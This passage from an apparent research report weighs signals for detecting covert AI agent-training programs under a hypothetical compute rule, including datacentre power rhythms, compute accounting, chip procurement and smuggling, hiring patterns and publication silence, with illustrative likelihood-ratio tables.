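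A single power meter for a whole facility might be enough to detect large training runs. During a run, the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes. The software detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it is at least 96 times as likely to flag training as inference.

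That result comes from simulated power data in which the main job accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, so it may not hold in a real building. The software also detects training only by its rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. Even if it worked perfectly, it would be as likely to flag ordinary product work as a covert agent program, so the ratio between the two would still be 1.

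### Training an agent and serving one

Training and serving are hard to tell apart for agents, because both consist largely of generating text, often with the same software. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collect measurements in which rollouts take between 49% and more than 90% of the time in a training step. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training experiments, also reports that generating rollouts takes most of the time.

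Some developers also use separate machines to update a model's weights and to generate rollouts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an H200 cluster with a small group of machines for updates and a larger group for rollouts. A classifier that judges each chip separately would probably label most of that cluster as inference, even though the whole cluster is working on one training run. A low share of chips flagged as training is therefore poor evidence that a company trains few agents.

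No published method appears to distinguish agent training from serving an agent product using outside measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's main text lists supervised training and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with more examples, but no reinforcement-learning rollouts. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three forms of fine-tuning. A study would have to run the same model on the same chips, once to serve customers and once to generate rollouts, and test whether a classifier could distinguish the two.

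Gholipour and colleagues list five differences between generation for customers and generation for training, and three of them might be visible in power or network traffic. Customers send requests at all hours, whereas a training run can give the chips a whole batch of tasks at once. Towards the end of a batch, a few long rollouts may continue while other chips wait. Training also changes the weights, so the developer has to send new ones to the generating machines after an update. An inspector could look for chips that start at full load, gradually fall idle and then receive a burst of data.

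This pattern is probably becoming less common for ordinary commercial reasons. At least four of the five developers discussed earlier keep generating rollouts while the weights change, so their chips don't sit idle. The other two differences are that training repeats many of the same tasks and that its software has to keep records, such as the probability of each generated token, that a service for customers may not need. These are harder to see from outside, because an inspector would have to read the tasks or examine the software.

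Even a reliable method for telling training from serving would mainly help check companies that claim they only serve models. A coding-assistant company openly does both, so an analyst would learn how it divides its chips between training and serving, but not what the training was for.

Rollout length and the number of ordinary processors do little to distinguish a covert program from ordinary product work. A covert program whose rollouts were as long as Xiaomi's would not stand out. Rollouts with more than a day of active work might be a signal, but the evidence is thin. None of the five published accounts describes such rollouts. Even if all five companies would have reported them, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

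Ordinary processors are even less informative because both kinds of developer need them to run sandboxes. Mellum 2's training also used separate services to check mathematical answers and grade written ones, and a covert program would need similar services.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to what the chips could have done. It is a better signal than the type of work because a permitted developer can truthfully name a project for every large block of chip-hours, while a covert program has to omit or misreport some of its chip-hours.

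Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. In one of them, auditors count the hours during which chips were active, then calculate how many of those hours the declared work should have needed:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (theoretical operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic that goes into useful work. Auditors deliberately assume a high value, because a low one would credit the operator with more hours than the work required. An honest but inefficient operator will therefore appear to have hours unaccounted for.

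Training Xiaomi's larger base model took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, by the earlier estimate. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it (both figures are illustrative). Training would then take 5.3 million chip-hours. Auditors who assume 50% utilisation can explain only 4.2 million, which leaves 1.1 million unexplained. This gap comes entirely from the auditors' assumption and involves no hidden training, but it is nearly as large as the compute Xiaomi used for all of the same model's reinforcement learning.

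Agent developers would seem to have even more unexplained chip hours, because generating text uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training a base model. If rollouts reached 10% utilisation and the auditors again assumed 50%, four-fifths of the rollout hours would be unexplained. Auditors therefore need a separate utilisation figure for generation. They could get one by re-running a sample of the declared work, which would also test whether the declaration was true.

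Several other innocent causes can add to the remainder:

- Idle chips: auditors who count installed chips instead of active ones will include hours when no work was available.
- Failed runs: after a crash, a developer goes back to the last saved copy and repeats the lost work. Abandoned experiments also use chip-hours without contributing to any finished model.
- Poor records: staff may run small jobs without logging them, or log them under the wrong project.

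An operator who forgets to declare harmless activity can look guilty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that records the current a chip draws during its declared work, then raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles the recordings. Inspectors therefore don't need examples of forbidden work. On one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But when the recordings left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

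Even complete records would leave many alarms to investigate. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips, although this rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Kimpson's test included only serving and idling as permitted work. An agent developer would also have to declare training, and a covert training run of the same kind might then resemble the recordings closely enough to pass.

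The value of a remainder depends on how much it varies among honest companies. Suppose, for illustration, that honest companies leave 10% of their chip-hours unexplained on average, and that auditors flag any company above 15%. A covert program adds the chip-hours it diverts to its company's ordinary remainder. If the remainders follow a bell curve, these are the likelihood ratios of a flag:

| Standard deviation among honest companies | Honest companies flagged | Ratio if the program diverts 5% of chip-hours | Ratio if it diverts 1% |
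|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 10.6% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.6% | 81 | 3.7 |

Halving the variation raises the ratio for the larger program from under 5 to about 81, so better records may help an analyst more than a better classifier. The higher ratio is only as reliable as the 0.6% rate used to calculate it, and auditors would need data on about 500 honest companies to support that rate by counting.

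Auditors can also tell the causes apart by following up. An idle chip draws little power. A failed run should have an error log and perhaps a saved copy of the half-trained model. Record-keeping should improve once auditors require a project name for every job. If a large remainder persists on the same chips for several months after that, most innocent explanations other than classified work become unlikely.

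A covert program could avoid leaving compute unaccounted for by declaring its training as product work. Re-running a sample of that training would confirm that the computation took place, but not that the company described its purpose truthfully, so auditors would also have to check whether the training tasks fit the declared product. The table's hit rate after follow-up goes no higher than 70% because some programs would hide this way.

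Scher and Thiergart say the operator must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. That may be feasible for a huge base model. But an agent run like Xiaomi's takes 1.3 million chip-hours by the estimate above, which is 0.15% of the 876 million that a company with 100,000 chips has in a year. That share is far smaller than any realistic error in the accounts.

A serious program would probably need many runs, including some that fail. Fifty runs of that size would take about 7% of the company's chip-hours, and auditors would have a reasonable chance of noticing. Compute accounting can limit the size of a covert program, but it can't rule one out at a large company.

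Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that no group could take part in a larger training run. This doesn't require a complete record of what the chips did. It would be less effective at preventing agent training, since most of Amazon's runs used only 16 chips.

### Capacity that nobody monitors

Accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about. As mentioned earlier, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even a determined search. In AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. The scenario's Covert Project Supplement estimates that the authorities would track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies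 such as Nvidia would help trace the rest.

The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of compute. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents (an illustrative figure), 1.5% would be 300,000, which is within MIRI's range. If each had roughly the capacity of the chips in the Xiaomi estimate, 300,000 could complete about 2,000 runs of that size in a year, and MIRI's low figure of 10,000 could complete more than 60.

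Both estimates are judgements about a search no one has carried out, and both assume that governments are trying hard. Without an agreement, the untracked share could be much larger. But not all untracked chips belong to covert programs. Many could be in gaming computers, at small companies, or with smugglers who rent them out for ordinary work. A covert program would have to bring enough of them together to use them.

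These chips also limit the hit rate of every signal that depends on inspecting declared sites. In the earlier illustration, six of ten covert programs were stand-alone and four were hidden inside companies. If all six use untracked chips, and auditors find a persistent remainder at half of the other four, the hit rate across all ten programs is 20%. Perfect accounting at every declared site would raise it to only 40%.

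## Procurement signals

Inspectors may never find an undeclared data centre, but its owner had to buy chips, and sellers, banks and customs offices keep records of what organisations buy and how they buy it. Permitted agent developers need nearly everything that a covert program needs, so the contents of an order are usually weak evidence of a covert program. A false name on the order is much stronger evidence, unless the buyer had some other reason to hide its identity.

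### The market for training environments

Firms such as Surge and Mercor used to sell mainly human-labelled data, but they now also sell training environments and tasks. Barber and Denain describe this market in a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, based on answers from 18 people at sellers and AI developers. More than 35 newer companies have joined it, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (RL means reinforcement learning). Most have fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

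Training environments for AI agents are getting more complex. Deeptune, which Mercor acquired in July 2026, had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts writes the tasks and the checks for whether a model has completed them. Halluminate, a nine-person company that specialises in financial work, has published a test in which an agent must edit a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal keep changing. Its chief executive estimates that environments have to become twice as complex every six to eight months to stay useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

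The prices below date from around the start of 2026. Most come from Barber and Denain's interviews, and Kourabi and Patel supply the figure for websites.

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring method | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging software Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one seller | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
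| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

An analyst can learn little from the number of environments in an order without knowing what kind they are. A coding environment often holds a single task, whereas a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. If the invented organisation in the first section bought 5,000 coding tasks, it paid between $1 million and $10 million, which is unremarkable in this market. If it bought 5,000 website copies, it paid $100 million, and a product company would have no obvious use for so many when OpenAI, a very large buyer, has bought hundreds.

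Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's actual yearly spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Spending would still be less than $500 million after that growth. Both figures could be right, since Anthropic may not spend all it discussed and the lower figure covers only two kinds of environment. But an analyst couldn't use either to determine whether a $200 million budget was normal.

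### What product companies buy

Halluminate's chief executive says that four of the top five American closed-model labs are paying customers. Since Halluminate concentrates on finance, the share of those labs that buys any environments should be at least 80%, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1.25. Five labs are a small sample, and a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to overstate the number of customers. But Patronus AI (2026), another seller, also claims most of the leading labs as customers, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic alone works with more than a dozen sellers.

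Smaller product companies depend less on environment sellers. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can build tasks from its users' data, and Prime Intellect runs an open-source hub of ready-made environments for smaller developers, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Demand is also spreading beyond the labs. A guest on Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* says that application companies have begun training agents in such environments. Jolyen (2026), in *Plurai Raises $13 Million to Improve AI Agent Reliability Through Simulations*, describes a start-up that copies an ordinary firm's systems so the firm can test agents on them. For developers that train their own agents, a false-alarm rate of 50–90% seems reasonable.

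A covert program might be less likely than a permitted developer to buy training environments from an outside seller, because a seller with three customers learns a good deal about what each of them is training. Barber and Denain report that permitted developers already build some environments themselves to keep their priorities confidential, and a covert program has more to hide. It could also generate simple environments automatically for a few dollars each. A large order from an outside seller could therefore be slight evidence against a covert program.

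Recorded computer use is harder to assess because few sellers describe it. Realset AI (2026) advertises recordings of experts working inside simulated shops, support desks and dispatch offices. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer examples a model can imitate, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. Developers who started late might share this preference whether their program is covert or permitted, so it does not help distinguish the two.

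Agent developers can rent AI chips and ordinary processors instead of buying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud companies "a path of least resistance" for organisations that American rules bar from buying advanced chips. Covert programs could also use remote access, so signals that depend on a purchase would detect fewer of them.

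The next table compares covert programs with permitted developers that train their own agents. All the rates are illustrative judgements, and only the rate for environments is even loosely based on a count.

| Purchase | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in large numbers | 40–90% | 50–90% | 0.4–1.8 |
| Servers with many ordinary processors | 30–80% | 40–80% | 0.4–2 |
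| Training environments from outside sellers | 30–90% | 50–90% | 0.3–1.8 |
| Copies of commercial software and websites | 30–80% | 30–80% | 0.4–2.7 |
| Tasks written by experts | 40–90% | 50–90% | 0.4–1.8 |
| Recorded computer use | 20–70% | 20–70% | 0.3–3.5 |

Every range includes 1, so none of these purchases should change an analyst's mind by itself. The range for recorded computer use is wider because we know less about it, and that doesn't make it a better signal.

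### Tasks that no product needs

The range of fields covered by the purchased tasks looks like a more promising signal than the number of tasks. An analyst could sort a year's purchased tasks by field and count those in fields where the company neither sells nor has announced a product. A count of more than half the tasks would be the signal.

Cost is the main reason to expect a ratio above 1. At the usual prices, 5,000 tasks outside the product range cost $1–10 million. Training on them would cost about $12 million more in computing, based on an estimate of about $2,400 per task from Mechanize, a seller of such tasks. A company that makes only accounting software would want a return on that spending, whereas a covert program would buy the tasks for their breadth.

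The company may be getting its money's worth, though. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI pools the data it buys for different projects and feeds it back into mid-training, which improves performance "across the board". They add that the labs deliberately look for variety and now spend more on fields such as photography and music. Xiaomi found that coding tasks made its model better at other work, which also suggests that training transfers between fields. But the accounting company would need transfer in the opposite direction, from unrelated work to accounting, and neither source measures the size of that benefit.

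Transfer also depends on the task. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics problems are easy to produce but transfer less well than other tasks, and a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills. The accounting company could reasonably buy practice in reading contracts or following long email threads, since its product has to do similar things, but it would find it harder to justify practice in running laboratory equipment.

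It might also be planning a product that it hasn't announced.

As with training across many domains, the signal is useful only when the declared products are narrow. Among such companies, perhaps 40–80% of covert programs and 20–50% of permitted developers would show the signal, a ratio of 0.8 to 4. An analyst could improve on this by excluding tasks that share skills with the product and waiting 18 months to see whether a new product explains the rest. If 20–60% of covert programs and 3–15% of permitted developers still had a large unexplained remainder, the ratio would be 1.3 to 20. The share of covert programs detected falls because they can get some breadth from related tasks and make the unrelated ones themselves.

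Inspectors could also ask the company to show that the extra tasks help. The company would train two copies of a small model, one with the unrelated tasks and one without, and compare them on the work its product does. A company that spends millions on data has probably run such comparisons already. Suppose that 70% of permitted developers with broad purchases could show a benefit, and that 40% of covert programs could as well, since some skills do transfer between tasks. Failure to show a benefit would then be twice as likely for a covert program as for a permitted developer (0.6 / 0.3 = 2), which is modest evidence but easy to obtain.

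### Why concealment is more informative

Training an agent requires chips and tasks, but developers don't need to hide who is buying them. Companies with nothing to hide seldom do so, because it costs money and may be a crime. If 5% of permitted developers disguise the buyer, a covert program is at most 20 times as likely to do so as a permitted developer (a likelihood ratio of 20).

Deception about the buyer or the use is a signal of a covert program, but ordinary confidentiality is not. Product companies pay four or five times as much for exclusive tasks, partly so that rivals can't train on them. In these deals the seller still knows who the customer is, and an inspector could read the contract.

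Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. *Signals in the Noise*, a report by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a two-year project that used machine learning on public records to look for illicit nuclear trade, where smugglers set up front companies and forge documents. One study of more than 4 million records produced 50 leads. A small team can investigate that many, but a lead is not proof of smuggling, and AI chips have far more innocent buyers than uranium equipment does.

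Property developers and investors use shell companies lawfully, and an AI company might buy data centre land through one to keep the price down. It has less reason to buy chips through a shell company if it could order them in its own name.

**False end users.** The buyer names an organisation that won't use the chips. Analysts can check whether the named user has room for them. US prosecutors who indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro allege that $2.5 billion of hardware went to a company that could neither store nor use such quantities. A large order for a firm in an unrelated trade is also worth questioning, but it isn't proof of fraud, since the firm may have real AI projects.

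**Split orders.** One smuggler's $120 million order, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, was so big that Nvidia required an on-site inspection. A buyer who wanted to avoid an inspection could place several smaller orders. But honest companies also split their purchases. Kourabi and Patel say that environment buying at Google DeepMind is decentralised and driven by researchers on different teams. Several orders just below an inspection threshold, all for delivery to the same address, would be harder to explain.

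Missing resale or support contracts may indicate a covert program. A company that says it bought chips to resell should have buyers, and one that says it runs them should have someone to repair them. But some permitted developers do their own repairs or buy used chips without support, so this signal is probably weak until someone surveys how many do.

**Purchases with no matching product.** Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they can turn into coding environments. If a coding-assistant company bought a bankrupt delivery service for this reason, an outsider would find no product that explained the purchase. Unreleased products and classified contracts also lead to purchases that outsiders can't match to a product, so this signal too becomes more reliable if the analyst waits.

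### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so many buyers conceal their purchases for reasons unrelated to agents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

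Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips that prosecutors or journalists say left lawful supply chains. Epoch discounts this figure for mistaken allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling was detected, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Thousands of simulated draws from these ranges give a median of about 530,000.

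The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, for a median of about 700,000 chips. The two results are reassuringly close, but they aren't fully independent because some of the same cases inform both. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total in the first estimate, and courts have not settled most of the allegations.

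Megaspeed shows how procurement and computing evidence can fit together. Epoch quotes reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that American officials noticed a similar gap. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report of nearly empty offices and chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips aren't training anything, so that detail fits a company waiting to move its stock better than one running a secret project on site.

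C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

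At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips. C4ADS therefore documented about a thousandth of Epoch's median, and it says its totals are almost certainly too low. Its findings are more useful for showing how people hide chips. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), buyers used their academic status to justify imports and often put the chips inside large orders covering many products and suppliers. An analyst who looks only for split orders would miss these purchases.

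### What the buyers wanted

The buyers' identities suggest purchases for military research, academic science and commercial AI. Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 procurement records and found military units and defence universities among the buyers. Reuters' 2024 article *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* lists a provincial earthquake administration and a space science centre as buyers. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two chips for its management school. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws on interviews with Chinese start-ups that say restricted chips are easy to get.

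Some of these buyers may have trained agents, but no tools-only rule existed for them to break, so every one of these purchases would have been a false alarm for an analyst looking for breaches. Even if ten covert programs had each bought 10,000 H100-equivalents from smugglers, those purchases would make up only 15% of Epoch's median estimate.

### How far smuggling weakens the signals

A few smugglers in the comparison group can sharply reduce a high ratio, as the earlier shell company example showed. The table repeats that calculation for all five forms of concealment, first among developers that can buy chips openly and then in a group where a tenth of the organisations are smugglers. The rates are again illustrative. The table assumes that 50–90% of smugglers use shell companies or false end users, 40–80% split orders or lack contracts, and 10–40% have no product or paying customers to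 explain their purchases.

| Signal | Hit rate | False-alarm rate, open buyers | Ratio, open buyers | Ratio with a tenth smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company buys the chips | 30–70% | 1–5% | 6–70 | 2–12 |
| False end user | 20–50% | 1–5% | 4–50 | 1.5–8 |
| Split orders | 20–50% | 5–20% | 1–10 | 0.8–6 |
| Missing resale or support contracts | 30–70% | 10–30% | 1–7 | 0.9–5 |
| No matching product after 18 months | 30–70% | 5–25% | 1.2–14 | 1.1–13 |

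Smugglers barely affect the last row, because most of them sell or rent out what they buy. Analysts shouldn't multiply the first two ratios, because a buyer that uses a shell company often has to name a false end user too.

The weight of a disguised purchase also depends on whether the buyer could have bought openly. An American coding-assistant company can order chips in its own name, so if it uses a shell company, the open-buyer column applies. A Chinese developer may have no lawful way to get the same chips. If a third of Chinese developers had bought chips through disguised channels, the ratio for such a purchase could not exceed 3.

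The next question is whom the buyer was hiding from. Many of the military notices that Costello examined named Nvidia products and appeared on official Chinese procurement sites. Someone had to deceive an American exporter to supply those chips, but the buyer hid nothing from its own government. A covert program under a tools-only rule would have to deceive the inspectors who enforce the rule, whereas a smuggler's customer may have no reason to deceive them. State secrecy is an exception, and The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* explains that when official Chinese records conceal a buyer's name, the buyer is generally a sensitive state organisation.

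A purchasing record with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence against a covert program. Northwestern Polytechnical also signed five contracts for rented computing capacity, and a covert program could rent all the capacity it needed. If only 30% of covert programs bought chips through shell companies, compared with 5% of permitted developers, finding no shell company would lower the odds of a covert program by about a quarter.

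## Hiring and personnel signals

A covert program can rent its chips and generate its own tasks, but it still needs people to run the training. Analysts can look for signs of those people in job advertisements, the movements of known researchers, and what those researchers publish or stop publishing. Permitted developers leave much the same signs, so these signals are mostly weak. A report from someone who knows the work's purpose can be much stronger, if the analyst can rule out a mistake or a lie.

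### Job advertisements

In April 2026, more than 47% of software development advertisements on the job site Indeed mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). Many of these jobs only involve using AI. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, counted only jobs that help build it and found 331,445 American advertisements in 2025, 0.8% of the total. An older method from their research centre at Georgetown University counts whole occupations. It finds 80 million AI jobs in advertisements since 2010, while the new method finds 1.6 million, so an analyst has to use the same definition for every company.

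Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* reports more than 86,000 job advertisements in 2025 that mentioned agentic AI skills. Such advertisements rose from 0.06% of all advertisements in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index*. The largest recruiters include Amazon, Microsoft, and consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture. Most of the advertisements use familiar titles such as software developer, so an analyst who searched only job titles would miss nearly all of them.

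These are shares of advertisements, but the false-alarm rate is the share of employers with at least one such advertisement, which can be much higher. The unsigned tracker gentic.news gives a figure of 3.9% for reinforcement learning, apparently as a share of the advertisements it follows. If each advertisement independently had a 3.9% chance of mentioning it, a company with 20 vacancies would have a 55% chance of at least one mention, and a company with 100 vacancies would have a 98% chance. These jobs cluster at certain companies, so the probabilities are too high for many employers. But a large company will advertise almost any rare role because it has so many vacancies.

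*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that five of six leading Chinese developers were advertising jobs in coding or coding agents. That is a false-alarm rate of 83%, which limits the likelihood ratio to 1.2. With only six companies, the 95% interval for the rate starts at 36%, so the limit could be as high as 2.8.

American developers advertise the same work. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found Anthropic recruiting for one team that builds training environments and manages the vendors that sell them, and for another that builds realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI has advertised a research job on a team that covers coding, tool use, computer use, coordination between agents and "long-horizon execution", meaning long tasks. The advertisement says the work will drive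 progress towards safe general and superhuman AI. OpenAI posted this very full description of a general agent program on its public careers page.

OpenAI was not under a tools-only rule when it did so. Under such a rule, companies would probably remove this wording whether or not they stopped the work, so analysts should give little weight to the wording of a job advertisement.

Wu and colleagues report that American developers ask technical applicants for an average of 5.5 years of experience, while Chinese developers ask for 1.6. A covert program in a hurry might recruit only experienced engineers, which would look unusual in China but not in the United States.

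### Roles that product companies rarely leave out

A stand-alone covert program has nothing to sell, so a lack of sales jobs may be more informative than the presence of technical ones. In March 2026, sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, compared with 12% and 7% for research. An employer that recruited agent trainers for 18 months but nobody to sell or support a product would not fit this pattern.

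A covert program would look less different from some permitted developers than from others. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 job advertisements was for sales, and Google DeepMind leaves selling to the rest of Google. The AI teams at ByteDance and Alibaba may also rely on their parent companies. So at least two and perhaps four of the ten developers in the two surveys do little or no sales hiring of their own, which limits the ratio to between 2.5 and 5. A lack of sales hiring should be a somewhat stronger signal for a company with no parent to sell its products.

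Job advertisements can expose a project that a company hasn't announced. Denain and Hutcheson found 15 openings at OpenAI for a consumer device. One was for an engineer to build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product, and another mentioned custom chips, so they could guess roughly what the device was. The openings were revealing because a chatbot company doesn't otherwise need camera engineers. A covert agent program would be harder to detect this way at a company that makes coding assistants, because it already employs every kind of engineer the program would want.

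A covert program may not advertise its jobs. If it is hidden inside a company, managers can hire through ordinary advertisements and assign people to it later. One "Research Engineer" listing may lead to ten hires or none. A stand-alone program could approach people directly, but this is also common in permitted work. Perry reports in *The Rise of AI in Job Postings* that employers use agencies and direct approaches more often for technical jobs with AI in the title than for other technical jobs. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay counted only seven research advertisements across ten research teams at OpenAI, and suggests private recruiting as one possible reason. Private recruiting and a shortage of advertisements are therefore weak evidence of a covert program.

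### Watching a few hundred people

MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Its post on cheating gives a gut estimate that without the top 500 people, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. If this is right, making sure that those 500 people aren't doing forbidden research looks feasible. By contrast, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimate that 519,000 people work in AI development in the United States.

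The length of the list matters a great deal. Suppose that each year 3% of AI staff leave for an employer that an analyst can't identify within six months, such as an unannounced start-up, and that a covert program recruits 20 people who drop out of view in the same way. Ten of the 20 come from the 5,000, including five from the top 500. All the figures except the sizes of the three groups are illustrative.

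| Group watched | Ordinary disappearances in a year | Recruits to the covert program | Chance that a given disappearance is a recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| 5,000 technical staff | 150 | 10 | 6% |
| 519,000 AI developers | 15,570 | 20 | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that a covert program started that year. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the 25% would fall to about 3%. An analyst could still look into 15 or 20 cases a year, and most would have a simple explanation.

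A covert agent program may not need anyone from the top 500. MIRI is concerned with superintelligence, which would require new methods, and its estimate is about the people who invent them. An agent program could follow published methods, as a group at Ohio State University did with the full training sequence. If the program were hidden inside a company, its best researchers would never appear to leave their known employer. MIRI also warns that watching people will become less useful if AI systems take over the research.

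Where people move is rarely informative. About 85% of advertisements at the leading American developers are for jobs in San Francisco, according to Wu and colleagues, and 93% of Chinese advertisements that give a location list Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so gathering everyone at one site in such a city is ordinary. It would be stranger for ten researchers to move to a remote town with a large data centre, because data centres normally need technicians on site rather than researchers. DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia advertisement, for example, was for data centre operations. Classified work could still explain such a move.

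### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942 he went through the scientific journals to catch up on nuclear fission. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that no one in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

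In the library's account, Stalin promptly followed this advice. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian says that information about German work reached Stalin separately, and that in September 1942 Stalin signed an order, drafted by the physicist Abram Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible.

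Flyorov was right about the Allies. A British committee had reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt had told his scientists to explore the idea that October. He was only partly right about Germany, which had a small uranium project but, in Holloway's account, essentially decided not to build a bomb. Soviet physicists had also gone quiet. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, but the German invasion kept the paper out of print and most of the work stopped. An American who studied Soviet journals in early 1942 could have wrongly drawn Flyorov's conclusion about the Soviet Union.

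The silence was worth noticing because physicists had been publishing so freely. In October 1939, for example, Rudolf Peierls published a paper on calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and Zeldovich and Khariton used it in their own work. If a group publishes λ papers a year on average, at random times, the probability of a year with none is

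e^(−λ)

At an average of 12 papers a year, the chance of a year with none is about 6 in a million. At one paper a year, it is 37%. Chance could not have stopped a whole busy field from publishing for two years, but war could have, even without a bomb programme.

### How much silence still tells

Denain and Hutcheson observe that AI companies guard their strategies closely. No one appears to have counted how many publish their agent-training methods, but suppose that 85% of commercial developers publish nothing about them in a given year. A covert program would then be at most 1.2 times as likely to stay silent as an ordinary commercial developer. A rule restricting publication of agent research would push that ratio even closer to 1, because every law-abiding developer would stop publishing.

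If a company stops publishing about agents, that is more informative when the company has published detailed reports on agent training, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi have. If it kept publishing about chatbots and chips, a general change of policy would be a poor explanation, though it might still be protecting a product. If 30% of covert programs at such companies caused a stop of this kind, and 10% of permitted developers stopped for commercial reasons, the likelihood ratio would be 3.

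A careful covert program can easily avoid this signal if its company keeps publishing about its permitted agent work. Flyorov might have noticed nothing if the Allies had continued to print a few harmless fission papers every year.

### Insider reports, true and false

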